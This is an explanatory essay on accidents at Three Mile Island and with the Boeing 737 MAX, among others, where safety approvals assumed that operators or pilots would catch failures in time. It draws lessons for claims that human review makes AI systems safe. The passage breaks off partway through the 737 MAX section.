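# Accidents where safety approval assumed unrealistic human responses, and what they mean for AI assurance

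## How a safety assessment counts on a person

A safety assessment lists what can go wrong with a system, how severe each failure would be and what keeps the risk acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its rule for large aircraft, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), defines a safety assessment as a structured process for finding the risks in an aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet the safety requirements. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety assessment often supplies much of that evidence.

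Both kinds of document commonly rely on people as well as equipment. They may state, for example, that the operator will close another valve if one sticks, or that the pilot will switch off the autopilot if it misbehaves. A backstop claim is a statement in a safety assessment that a named person will detect, diagnose and correct a given failure in the time available. The person is usually named by role, such as the captain or the shift operator.

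Claims of this kind have failed in some well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators reduced the flow of cooling water to a reactor that was already losing it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, who was meant to supervise the car and take over when it erred, was looking away from the road. Tesla drivers have died in crashes while Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was on. Companies that build or use AI systems now make a similar claim when they write that a person will review a model's output, or approve its actions, before anything irreversible happens.

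### Severity grades and what follows from them

Aviation regulators have put numbers on the method. The manufacturer considers what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned, and gives every failure a hazard classification, a severity grade that sets how rare the manufacturer must show the failure to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on how manufacturers can show that they meet the rules, lists these grades.

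| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more crew work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
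| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

The limits are orders of magnitude, and the FAA treats them as guidelines for judgment because data on component failures are seldom precise. The grade also determines how much proof the manufacturer must provide. For a major failure, a good service record on similar equipment or a qualitative argument is often enough. The manufacturer normally has to analyze each hazardous or catastrophic failure in detail, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions.

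The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognize a failure and act on it among the factors that can lower the failure's severity grade. If a failure would bring the aircraft down without intervention, but the engineers judge that any trained crew would correct it with only a brief increase in workload, they may grade it major instead of catastrophic. The acceptable failure rate then rises ten-thousandfold, from one in a billion hours to one in 100,000, and the rule that no single failure may cause the outcome no longer applies. The FAA adds that crew action should not substitute for proper design, and that the manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

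Boeing made such a judgment about MCAS, the 737 MAX software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time to an unintended activation and classified that failure as major in normal flight. It then had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, not the stricter requirements for more severe hazards. A false reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was enough to activate MCAS.

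### The steps of a backstop claim

"The pilot will correct it" sounds like one event. It is at least five:

1. Signal: the failure produces something a person can perceive, such as an alarm, an odd reading or a force on the controls.
2. Detection: the person notices it.
3. Diagnosis: the person works out what has failed.
4. Choice of action: the person picks the right response.
5. Execution: the person carries it out correctly.

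The claim is true only if every step succeeds, so the whole chain can be much less reliable than any one step. If each of five steps succeeds 95 times in 100 once the steps before it have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 77 times in 100.

The reasons Boeing gave the NTSB in 2019 for the major grade fit this scheme closely. Boeing said pilots would readily recognize the unintended movement from the turning trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier control column (signal and detection). They would see continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a familiar failure (diagnosis), and follow the procedure for it (choice of action). The control column alone, or the trim, would be enough to return the aircraft to level flight (execution). The weakness the NTSB identified was mostly in diagnosis. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but left out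 the other alerts that the same faulty sensor would trigger, so nobody had checked whether pilots would identify the right problem among several.

Every step also takes time. The available time runs from the start of a failure to the point after which no human action can prevent harm. Against it stand the recognition time, which a person needs to notice the failure, and the reaction time, the further time needed to begin the right action. The claim holds only if

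delay before the signal + recognition time + reaction time + time to carry out the action < available time.

Suppose a fault in a chemical plant leaves 30 seconds to close a valve before the plant is lost. The alarm sounds after 5 seconds, the operator notices it 4 seconds later and spends 15 seconds finding the cause and choosing a response, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. The total is 34 seconds, so the plant is lost even though the operator made no mistake. An average total of 29 seconds would not help much, since slower operators would still be too late.

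Current FAA guidance asks manufacturers to verify most of this chain by confirming that the aircraft gives the indication in all relevant situations, that the crew will recognize it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. A warning should also come while the aircraft and its crew can still prevent the worst outcome. In the 737 MAX case, Indonesian investigators concluded that unrealistic assumptions gave pilots just four seconds to respond, ThePrint reported.

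### What the miss rate does to the accident rate

The miss rate is the share of real failures that the person fails to catch. For a failure that causes an accident unless somebody corrects it,

accident rate = failure rate of the automation × miss rate.

Suppose the automation fails once in 100,000 hours. If the person fails to correct it 1 time in 100, there is one accident in 10 million hours. If the person fails 1 time in 2, there is one accident in 200,000 hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such accident a year in the first case and fifty in the second. The equipment is the same in both cases, so testing it would not reveal the difference.

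The same formula can be used to work out how reliable the person must be to meet a safety target. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and the target is one accident in a billion hours, the crew may miss only 1 failure in 10,000. The miss rate also has to be the rate for this particular failure in the conditions it creates, because a rate from calm, routine work may be far too low.

Aviation safety assessments generally do not estimate the crew's miss rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the version Boeing worked under, stated that numerical estimates of crew error were not feasible. It therefore let manufacturers take "full credit" for any task that a crew could realistically be expected to perform correctly and on time, which amounts to a miss rate of zero in the multiplication. The 2024 version still describes such estimates as infeasible, and it lets the manufacturer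 treat the corrective action as done if the crew can recognize the indications and the workload is not excessive.

This policy is defensible because a made-up error probability can look more scientific than the judgment of experienced pilots, and because the credit comes with conditions. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength, and the design must keep the opportunities for error small. But the FAA's own *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) acknowledges that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make errors. Engineers may calculate a sensor's failure rate to one part in a billion, while the same assessment gives the crew either full credit or none. An error in that credit can easily outweigh the precision of the rest of the calculation.

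### Why supervisors miss failures

Psychologists had reasons to doubt a miss rate near zero long before the 737 MAX. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to leave people with the tasks they are least suited to. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

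Taking over an automated process is hard because the skills for controlling it fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring the process may have become a beginner at controlling it. The operator also lacks knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must suddenly take over after a long stretch of monitoring has had no such preparation, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

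She was blunter about monitoring. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm must therefore detect problems, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

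Bainbridge thought people could still serve as a backstop, and she recommended that they practise regularly, on the real process or in a simulator. She observed that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training. But for failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however much it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

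Her paper is a short argument, mainly about process plants, and it contains no miss rates. Its main claims appear to have held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of later cases, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. A review of published cases cannot establish how widespread they are, however. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that monitors need skill to know what to look for.

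Researchers now distinguish several ways supervision weakens. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they monitor for them; a break may help. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It comes more from the system's good record than from time spent monitoring, so a rested person can be complacent in the first minute of a shift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A doctor who overlooks a tumor because the software left it unmarked shows this bias, even if the doctor studied the scan carefully.

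Because of complacency, the two numbers multiplied above may not be independent. Suppose that engineers make the automation ten times as reliable, so that it fails once in a million hours, and that supervisors miss 1 in 10 failures instead of 1 in 100 because they now almost never see one. The accident rate stays at one in 10 million hours. Experiments are needed to find out whether real supervisors respond this strongly.

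### Who approved what

Of these systems, only the 737 MAX was "certified" by a regulator in the exact sense. The FAA issued it a type certificate, which is a formal finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA relied partly on Boeing's work for this approval, because manufacturers write the safety assessments and the FAA reviews and accepts them. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that some Boeing employees held FAA authority to approve design changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined how the aircraft was approved in 2017, found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees. It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS.

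The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed Three Mile Island. A nuclear licence allows a particular company to run a particular plant under stated conditions, so it covers the operating organization as well as the design.

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. No agency approves a model before it goes on sale, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Tesla therefore did not need a regulator to accept any claim about how attentive Autopilot's drivers would be. Uber's test system had no technical approval. The company assumed that a safety driver would catch the system's errors, and no outside body had to agree before the car went onto public roads.

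### What different kinds of evidence can show

An accident investigation can show that people did not respond as a safety assessment assumed, and often at which step their response differed. It cannot show how often this happens, because investigators mostly study cases that ended badly. The 737 MAX investigations include a rare case that ended safely. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew faced the same sensor fault in the same aircraft, eventually cut off the electric trim and landed. The NTSB found that this crew's responses did not match Boeing's assumptions either. These three flights refute the claim that pilots will always respond as assumed, but they are far too few to estimate how often pilots will.

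Human reliability calculations can show which step in a chain matters most, but they are no better than the error rates that analysts put into them. Experiments can measure those rates, and response times, under known conditions. But participants know they are being watched, and they usually meet far more failures in an afternoon than in years of ordinary work.

Laws, safety frameworks and company risk assessments show what people have claimed or promised about human review, not whether it works. Records from deployed AI systems are better evidence of whether it works, but they are easy to misread. If reviewers reject 1 output in 100, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The rejection rate cannot distinguish the two unless someone independently finds out which outputs were wrong.

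## Three Mile Island: operators who could not tell what had failed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. Investigators expected the radiation that escaped to have little or no effect on public health.

Two large inquiries reconstructed the accident. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin to lead the second inquiry, which reported in January 1980. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The operators cut most of it within five minutes because they believed the reactor had too much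 water.

### What the operators could measure

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the core at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure high enough to keep the water liquid at around 600°F. The water carries heat to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The steam from the feedwater drives a turbine.

A tall tank called the pressurizer is connected to the reactor's cooling loop and keeps the loop's pressure steady. It normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top opens to let some steam out. If the relief valve leaks or sticks open, operators can close a block valve behind it from the control room.

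The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself. Operators read the level in the pressurizer and inferred that if there was water in the pressurizer, the reactor had to be full. This inference works as long as the pressurizer is the only place that contains steam.

### The first two and a half hours

Shortly after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor rose. The relief valve opened after about three seconds, and the reactor shut itself down after eight. All of this was normal. After about 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

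Backup feedwater pumps had started, but somebody had left a valve closed on each of their two lines, so no water got through. An operator discovered this after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission judged that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it distracted the crew.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. The pressurizer level was rising quickly. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. More water was now leaving through the relief valve than coming in. Within about a minute, water in the cooling loop began to boil.

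The core stayed cool enough for over an hour because the main pumps were still driving a mixture of water and steam through it. The mixture made the pumps vibrate badly. To protect them, the operators turned off two after about 73 minutes and the other two after about 100. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon uncovered.

At 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, the crew closed the block valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. That stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and the crew did not restore steady pumped cooling until the evening. Rogovin's group estimated that much of the fuel would have melted if the valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, but engineers who looked inside the reactor in the 1980s found that much of it had melted during the accident.

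The crew therefore had more than an hour and a half to act. They needed only a few seconds to close the block valve or turn the injection back on. This case would easily have passed a safety assessment that checked only whether operators had enough time. The operators misdiagnosed the problem, and the extra time did little to correct their mistake because most of what they saw fitted the explanation they already had.

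### Why the wrong explanation fitted

A leak usually lowers both the pressure and the pressurizer level. But when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure falls, water in the rest of the loop starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer toward the opening. So the level rises while the reactor is losing water.

The plant's procedure for a loss of coolant listed falling pressure and falling level as symptoms. The operators had trained on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which designed the reactor. The Kemeny Commission found that this simulator could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure. A senior engineer who came in before 5 a.m. said he had never seen this combination either.

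Their training had also taught them to fear a full pressurizer, which operators call "going solid". Without its cushion of steam, the system cannot absorb small changes in water volume, so the pressure can swing sharply and damage pipes or valves. If the system is intact, an operator who sees the level rising while two large pumps add water has a good reason to turn the pumps down.

The relief valve's indicator light supported the same conclusion. A year earlier, the valve had opened during testing, when the control room had no indication of its position. The company then added the light, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open. When the command ended, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

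| What the crew saw | How they interpreted it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve light went out | The valve had closed | The command had ended, but the valve was stuck open |
| The pressurizer level rose | The system had too much water | Steam elsewhere was pushing water into the pressurizer |
| The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot | The valve had a small leak, as it had for weeks | Coolant was pouring through the pipe |
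| The main pumps vibrated | The pumps were at risk of damage | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators could have detected the leak from the gauges for the tank that collected water from the relief valve, but those gauges were on a panel behind the main one.

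### The assumption in the design

The plant had the equipment to survive a stuck relief valve, since the injection pumps could replace the lost water and the block valve could stop the loss. But the design depended on the operators to recognize a small leak from the top of the pressurizer, or at least to leave the injection running until they knew what was wrong.

This is an unusual backstop claim because the operators had to both correct a failure and leave running a safety system that was correcting it for them. The formula in the previous section, failure rate times miss rate, covers a person who fails to help but not one who makes things worse. An assessment that counts the emergency pumps as protection should therefore include the chance that a confused crew will turn them off.

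The Kemeny Commission also found that the relief valve did not count as "safety-related", a label that brought stricter requirements, because there was a block valve behind it. The block valve did not count as safety-related either, because there was a relief valve in front of it. As a result, neither valve had to meet the stricter requirements, although the block valve was useful only if somebody knew that the relief valve was open. Boeing's assumption about pilots had a similar effect on the grading of MCAS four decades later.

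### The warnings before the accident

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a B&W reactor, had already made the same mistake on September 24, 1977. The plant lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators stopped the injection. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so the core produced little heat and suffered no damage.

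Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, wrote to colleagues on November 1, 1977, proposing that the company give its customers clearer instructions on when to stop injection. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given their training, and worried that Kelly's proposal would lead to full pressurizers. B&W therefore knew that its training had produced the operators' response.

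Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analyses of emergency cooling, took up the matter in February 1978. He warned that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he called for prompt correction. He proposed that operators leave high-pressure injection on until one of two conditions held:

1. The separate low-pressure injection system had started, was delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had been stable for about 10 minutes.
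2. The reactor had returned to its normal operating pressure, and the water leaving it was no hotter than normal.

Neither condition held at Three Mile Island when the operators cut the flow. The pressure was far below normal, but still much too high for the low-pressure pumps to deliver water. A crew that followed Dunn's rule would have left the injection on even if it knew nothing about the relief valve.

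The instruction did not reach the operators. In August 1978 another B&W manager asked the company's plant integration group to determine whether the rule might cause pressurizers to fill up, and the group had not answered when the accident happened.

Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that had ordered B&W reactors, reached a similar conclusion by analyzing very small leaks. He argued that operators might stop injection too soon because the pressurizer level was an unreliable guide to the water in the reactor. The Authority sent his work to B&W in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had been pressing his own concerns about Davis-Besse and finally met two of the agency's commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

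By July 1979 two newspaper articles had suggested that B&W's analyses of Davis-Besse might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if operators had received them in time. NRC's internal memorandum *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* addressed that question. Dunn's rule covered the very action that turned a leak into a meltdown, and B&W had over a year to send it out, though nobody can be certain that the crew would have remembered and obeyed a new instruction at four in the morning.

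### The dispute over blame

The Kemeny Commission gave inappropriate operator action as the main reason a small failure became a serious accident. It traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Rogovin's group put much of the blame on the management of the industry and the NRC.

Other reviewers mostly agreed that the accident had no single cause. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, compared eight investigations. Its *Three Mile Island* (1980) lists equipment malfunctions, poor designs, and inadequate training and procedures among the causes on which most investigators agreed. According to GAO, the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

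There is still a serious case for blaming the operators more. The pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285°F. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, a reading of 200°F meant the valve was open, and under another, operators should have closed the block valve at 130°F. The pressure stayed low for two hours, which is hard to explain in a system with too much water. The tank that collected water from the relief valve overflowed into the reactor building about 15 minutes into the accident, and the building's temperature and pressure rose. The Davis-Besse crew had started with the same misunderstanding and still found the open valve in about 20 minutes. When the plant's owner sued B&W over the missing warnings, B&W blamed the operators in court, and the two companies settled in 1983 without a verdict.

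The operators had an innocent reason for discounting the pipe temperatures, though this is the hardest of the missed evidence to excuse. The valve had been leaking for weeks, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of around 200°F on ordinary days. He recalled readings in the 230s during the accident, lower than the recorded peak. The plant had kept running with a known leak that made one of its few useful warnings look routine, a bad decision that managers as well as operators had accepted.

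*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an Atomic Insights blog post about the dispute, accepts that the operators made errors but argues that they made all of them after the plant had left its design basis as then understood (the range of failures engineers had analyzed). This is a good defense of the decision to cut injection, since neither the procedures nor the simulator covered a leak with a rising water level, but a weaker one of the crew's response to the hot pipe, which written procedures did cover.

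Davis-Besse is probably the best evidence for the commission's view. Two crews at different companies, 18 months apart, met the same rare failure, and both turned off the water the reactor needed. Unusual carelessness at Three Mile Island would not explain why a different crew had made the same choice, or why B&W engineers had predicted that others would.

For a safety assessment, however, what operators will do matters more than whether they are at fault. Even if the Three Mile Island crew should have noticed the hot pipe, they didn't, and the designers had relied on whoever was on shift to notice it. Replacing the operators would have helped only if the new ones had been less likely to make this mistake, and people with the same training and instruments might not have been.

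The same reasoning applies to adding people. Supervisors and engineers joined the original crew during the first two hours, and for most of that time none of them realized that the valve was open. If three people each independently miss a problem half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if their shared training leads them to mistake the problem for something else, the chance that all three miss it may be close to one in two.

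The accident disproves the claim that operators will always recognize this leak, but two cases, counting Davis-Besse, are too few to estimate how often they would miss it. They are better evidence of why the assumption failed. A leak in this location reverses the reading that operators rely on to diagnose it, and would do so again with any crew on duty.

### What the industry changed

Of the many changes the NRC ordered, perhaps the most important for backstop claims was a new kind of emergency procedure. Under the old event-based procedures, operators first decided what had happened, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe, and then opened the procedure for that event. Even careful operators would follow the wrong instructions if they chose the wrong event.

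Symptom-based procedures do not require a diagnosis first. Operators check whether the reactor is shut down, whether the core is covered with water that is not boiling, and whether heat is leaving at the right rate. If one of these conditions fails, they restore it, and work out the cause afterwards. For cooling, a key measure is the subcooling margin:

subcooling margin = boiling point of water at the current pressure − actual temperature of the water.

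At 2,150 psi water boils at about 645°F, so water leaving the core at 605°F has a margin of about 40 degrees. If the pressure drops to 1,350 psi, the boiling point falls to roughly 580°F, and water at that temperature has no margin. The rule is that when the margin is gone, operators run the injection pumps at full flow whatever the pressurizer level is. At Three Mile Island, operators using this rule would have reached the right answer within minutes, from pressure and temperature readings already available in the control room.

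With these procedures, operators no longer have to complete the diagnosis step, one of the five in the previous section, before taking the first protective action. The procedures still depend on correct instruments and on operators following the steps as written. They can also call for injection that turns out to be unnecessary, with some risk of filling the pressurizer. The industry accepted that risk because an overfull system is usually much less dangerous than an uncovered core.

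The NRC also required plants to install a direct indication of whether the relief valve was open, which the Three Mile Island operators had lacked. Some evidence suggests that this makes a large difference. When a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974, the operators found it in about three minutes, compared with 142 minutes at Three Mile Island. A reader's comment on Jack Devanney's newsletter, which cites the Rogovin report, attributes the Beznau operators' speed to a mechanical position indicator in the control room. This account is secondhand, and Beznau had a different manufacturer and crew, so the indicator may not explain the whole gap.

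Plants also had to review the design of their control rooms. Rogovin's inquiry had commissioned a study of the subject, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980). Some of the faults at Three Mile Island were simple. For example, a maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown that the backup feedwater valves were closed.

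Finally, each shift gained a technical adviser, an engineer who could stand back from the controls and think about the plant as a whole. The accident gives this idea some support, because the person who suggested closing the block valve had just walked in. When the NRC later checked whether advisers were available, it found them in the control room or immediately available at most operating plants, with deficiencies at three, according to NRC's *Issue 125*. The check did not measure whether advisers catch mistaken diagnoses, which would have required testing them with failures that mislead the rest of the crew.

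Davis-Besse had another emergency on June 9, 1985, when it lost all feedwater. An operator error and several equipment malfunctions made it worse. UCS (2005), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites an NRC estimate that the core could have begun to be uncovered in 37 minutes without successful intervention. The operators corrected the error, worked around the broken equipment and restored the water in time. They had an advantage over the crew at Three Mile Island because they knew the steam generators were not getting water and could concentrate on restoring it.

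## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots assumed to respond within four seconds

Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond correctly to a flight-control failure within about four seconds, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had more than an hour and a half to correct their mistake. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated the MCAS flight-control software, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

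Besides the NTSB, two groups examined how the aircraft was approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which worked for about five months. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. Its conclusions about blame come from one party, but the internal Boeing emails and documents it quotes are valuable evidence on their own.

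### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, it found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. If the angle of attack gets too high, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the nose-up tendency.

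MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail. Pilots usually raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind the stabilizer. They then trim the airplane by adjusting the stabilizer so they do not have to keep pulling or pushing. Switches on each pilot's control wheel run the electric trim motor. A pair of cutout switches disconnects the motor, and the pilots can then trim by turning a large wheel by hand. A badly trimmed stabilizer can overpower the elevator, so pulling the column no longer brings the nose up.

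The system worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to the NTSB, its cycle was as follows:

1. The angle-of-attack reading rose above a threshold, which depended on the aircraft's speed.
2. MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. If the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. If the pilot used the trim switches, the movement stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again.

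When the angle of attack really is high, pushing the nose down reduces the angle and the cycle ends. But when the sensor is wrong, the nose can drop a long way without changing the reading, so MCAS would start again after every correction until the pilots cut the power to the trim motor, extended the flaps or engaged the autopilot.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The count includes minor adjustments, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but it shows Boeing had good reason to expect faulty readings.

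In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either accident flight.

### The extension to low speed

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and unusually hard maneuvers. This version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the extra load people feel in a tight turn) were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading would not have triggered it in gentle flight. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

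In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and ordinary g-forces, and raised its limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. A single false reading could now activate MCAS during a normal climb after takeoff.

The larger limit worried the designers less than one might expect, because a given stabilizer movement has less effect at low speed. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and concluded that the safety assessment did not need revision. Pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator, according to the NTSB, and Boeing left the hazard classification unchanged. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software that included low speeds.

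Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. Most 737 MAX pilots therefore did not know the system existed until after the first crash.

### Four assumptions behind the grade "major"

Boeing told the NTSB that it had used these assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS failures in a simulator:

1. Pilots readily recognize a movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
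2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorized in training.

Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance. If all four assumptions hold, an unintended MCAS activation only gives the crew some extra work, which fits the grade "major".

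The third assumption, that the pilot would immediately trim away high control forces after a failure, matters most. The FAA's flight-test guide let manufacturers treat these forces as brief for that reason. A manufacturer that accepts this has little reason to examine what happens when the forces persist or build up.

Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unintended activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had relied on pilot action as a primary protection before it considered removing the hazard or adding design features or warnings. This went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design, and it made the safety argument depend much more than necessary on the claim that pilots would act as a backstop.

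Boeing graded an MCAS failure "major" in the normal range of flight and "hazardous" in more extreme maneuvers. A hazardous failure is allowed about once in 10 million hours. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a maneuver and multiplied the chance of a failure by that figure, so the system itself could fail up to about once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers considered this a nonstandard way to show compliance, because the FAA had intended the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing test flights.

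### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance on test flights often assumes one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reconstructed how these figures supported the MCAS assessment. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the movement before the pilot responded would be

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees.

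A pilot should easily be able to correct an error of about 1.1 degrees. But MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in about 9.3 seconds, so a pilot who responds after 10 seconds has to correct the full movement, more than twice what the assessment allowed for. With the flaps up, the pilot's switches move the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees per second, so reversing 1.08 degrees takes about 5.4 seconds and reversing 2.5 degrees takes 12.5.

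The four seconds had a sensible purpose in flight testing. A test pilot who knows that a failure is coming could correct it at once and make the aircraft look safer than it is, so the FAA told test pilots to wait. Manufacturers seem to have used this minimum delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond, even though airline pilots don't know that a failure is coming, let alone which one.

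The reviewers found no studies that supported either the one-second or the three-second figure. They traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and questioned whether it still made sense now that pilots rely more on automation. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so few had reason to measure recognition times.

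The evidence the reviewers did find suggested that pilots take longer. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Those pilots usually have less training than airline crews, but a NASA study of working airline pilots also found response times substantially longer than those in the guidance.

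### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result "catastrophic".

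The engineer rightly asked whether pilots who had been told about MCAS would respond quickly enough to justify the grade "hazardous", or whether Boeing should raise the grade to "catastrophic" because some would not. A design that relied on one sensor should not have passed under the "catastrophic" grade.

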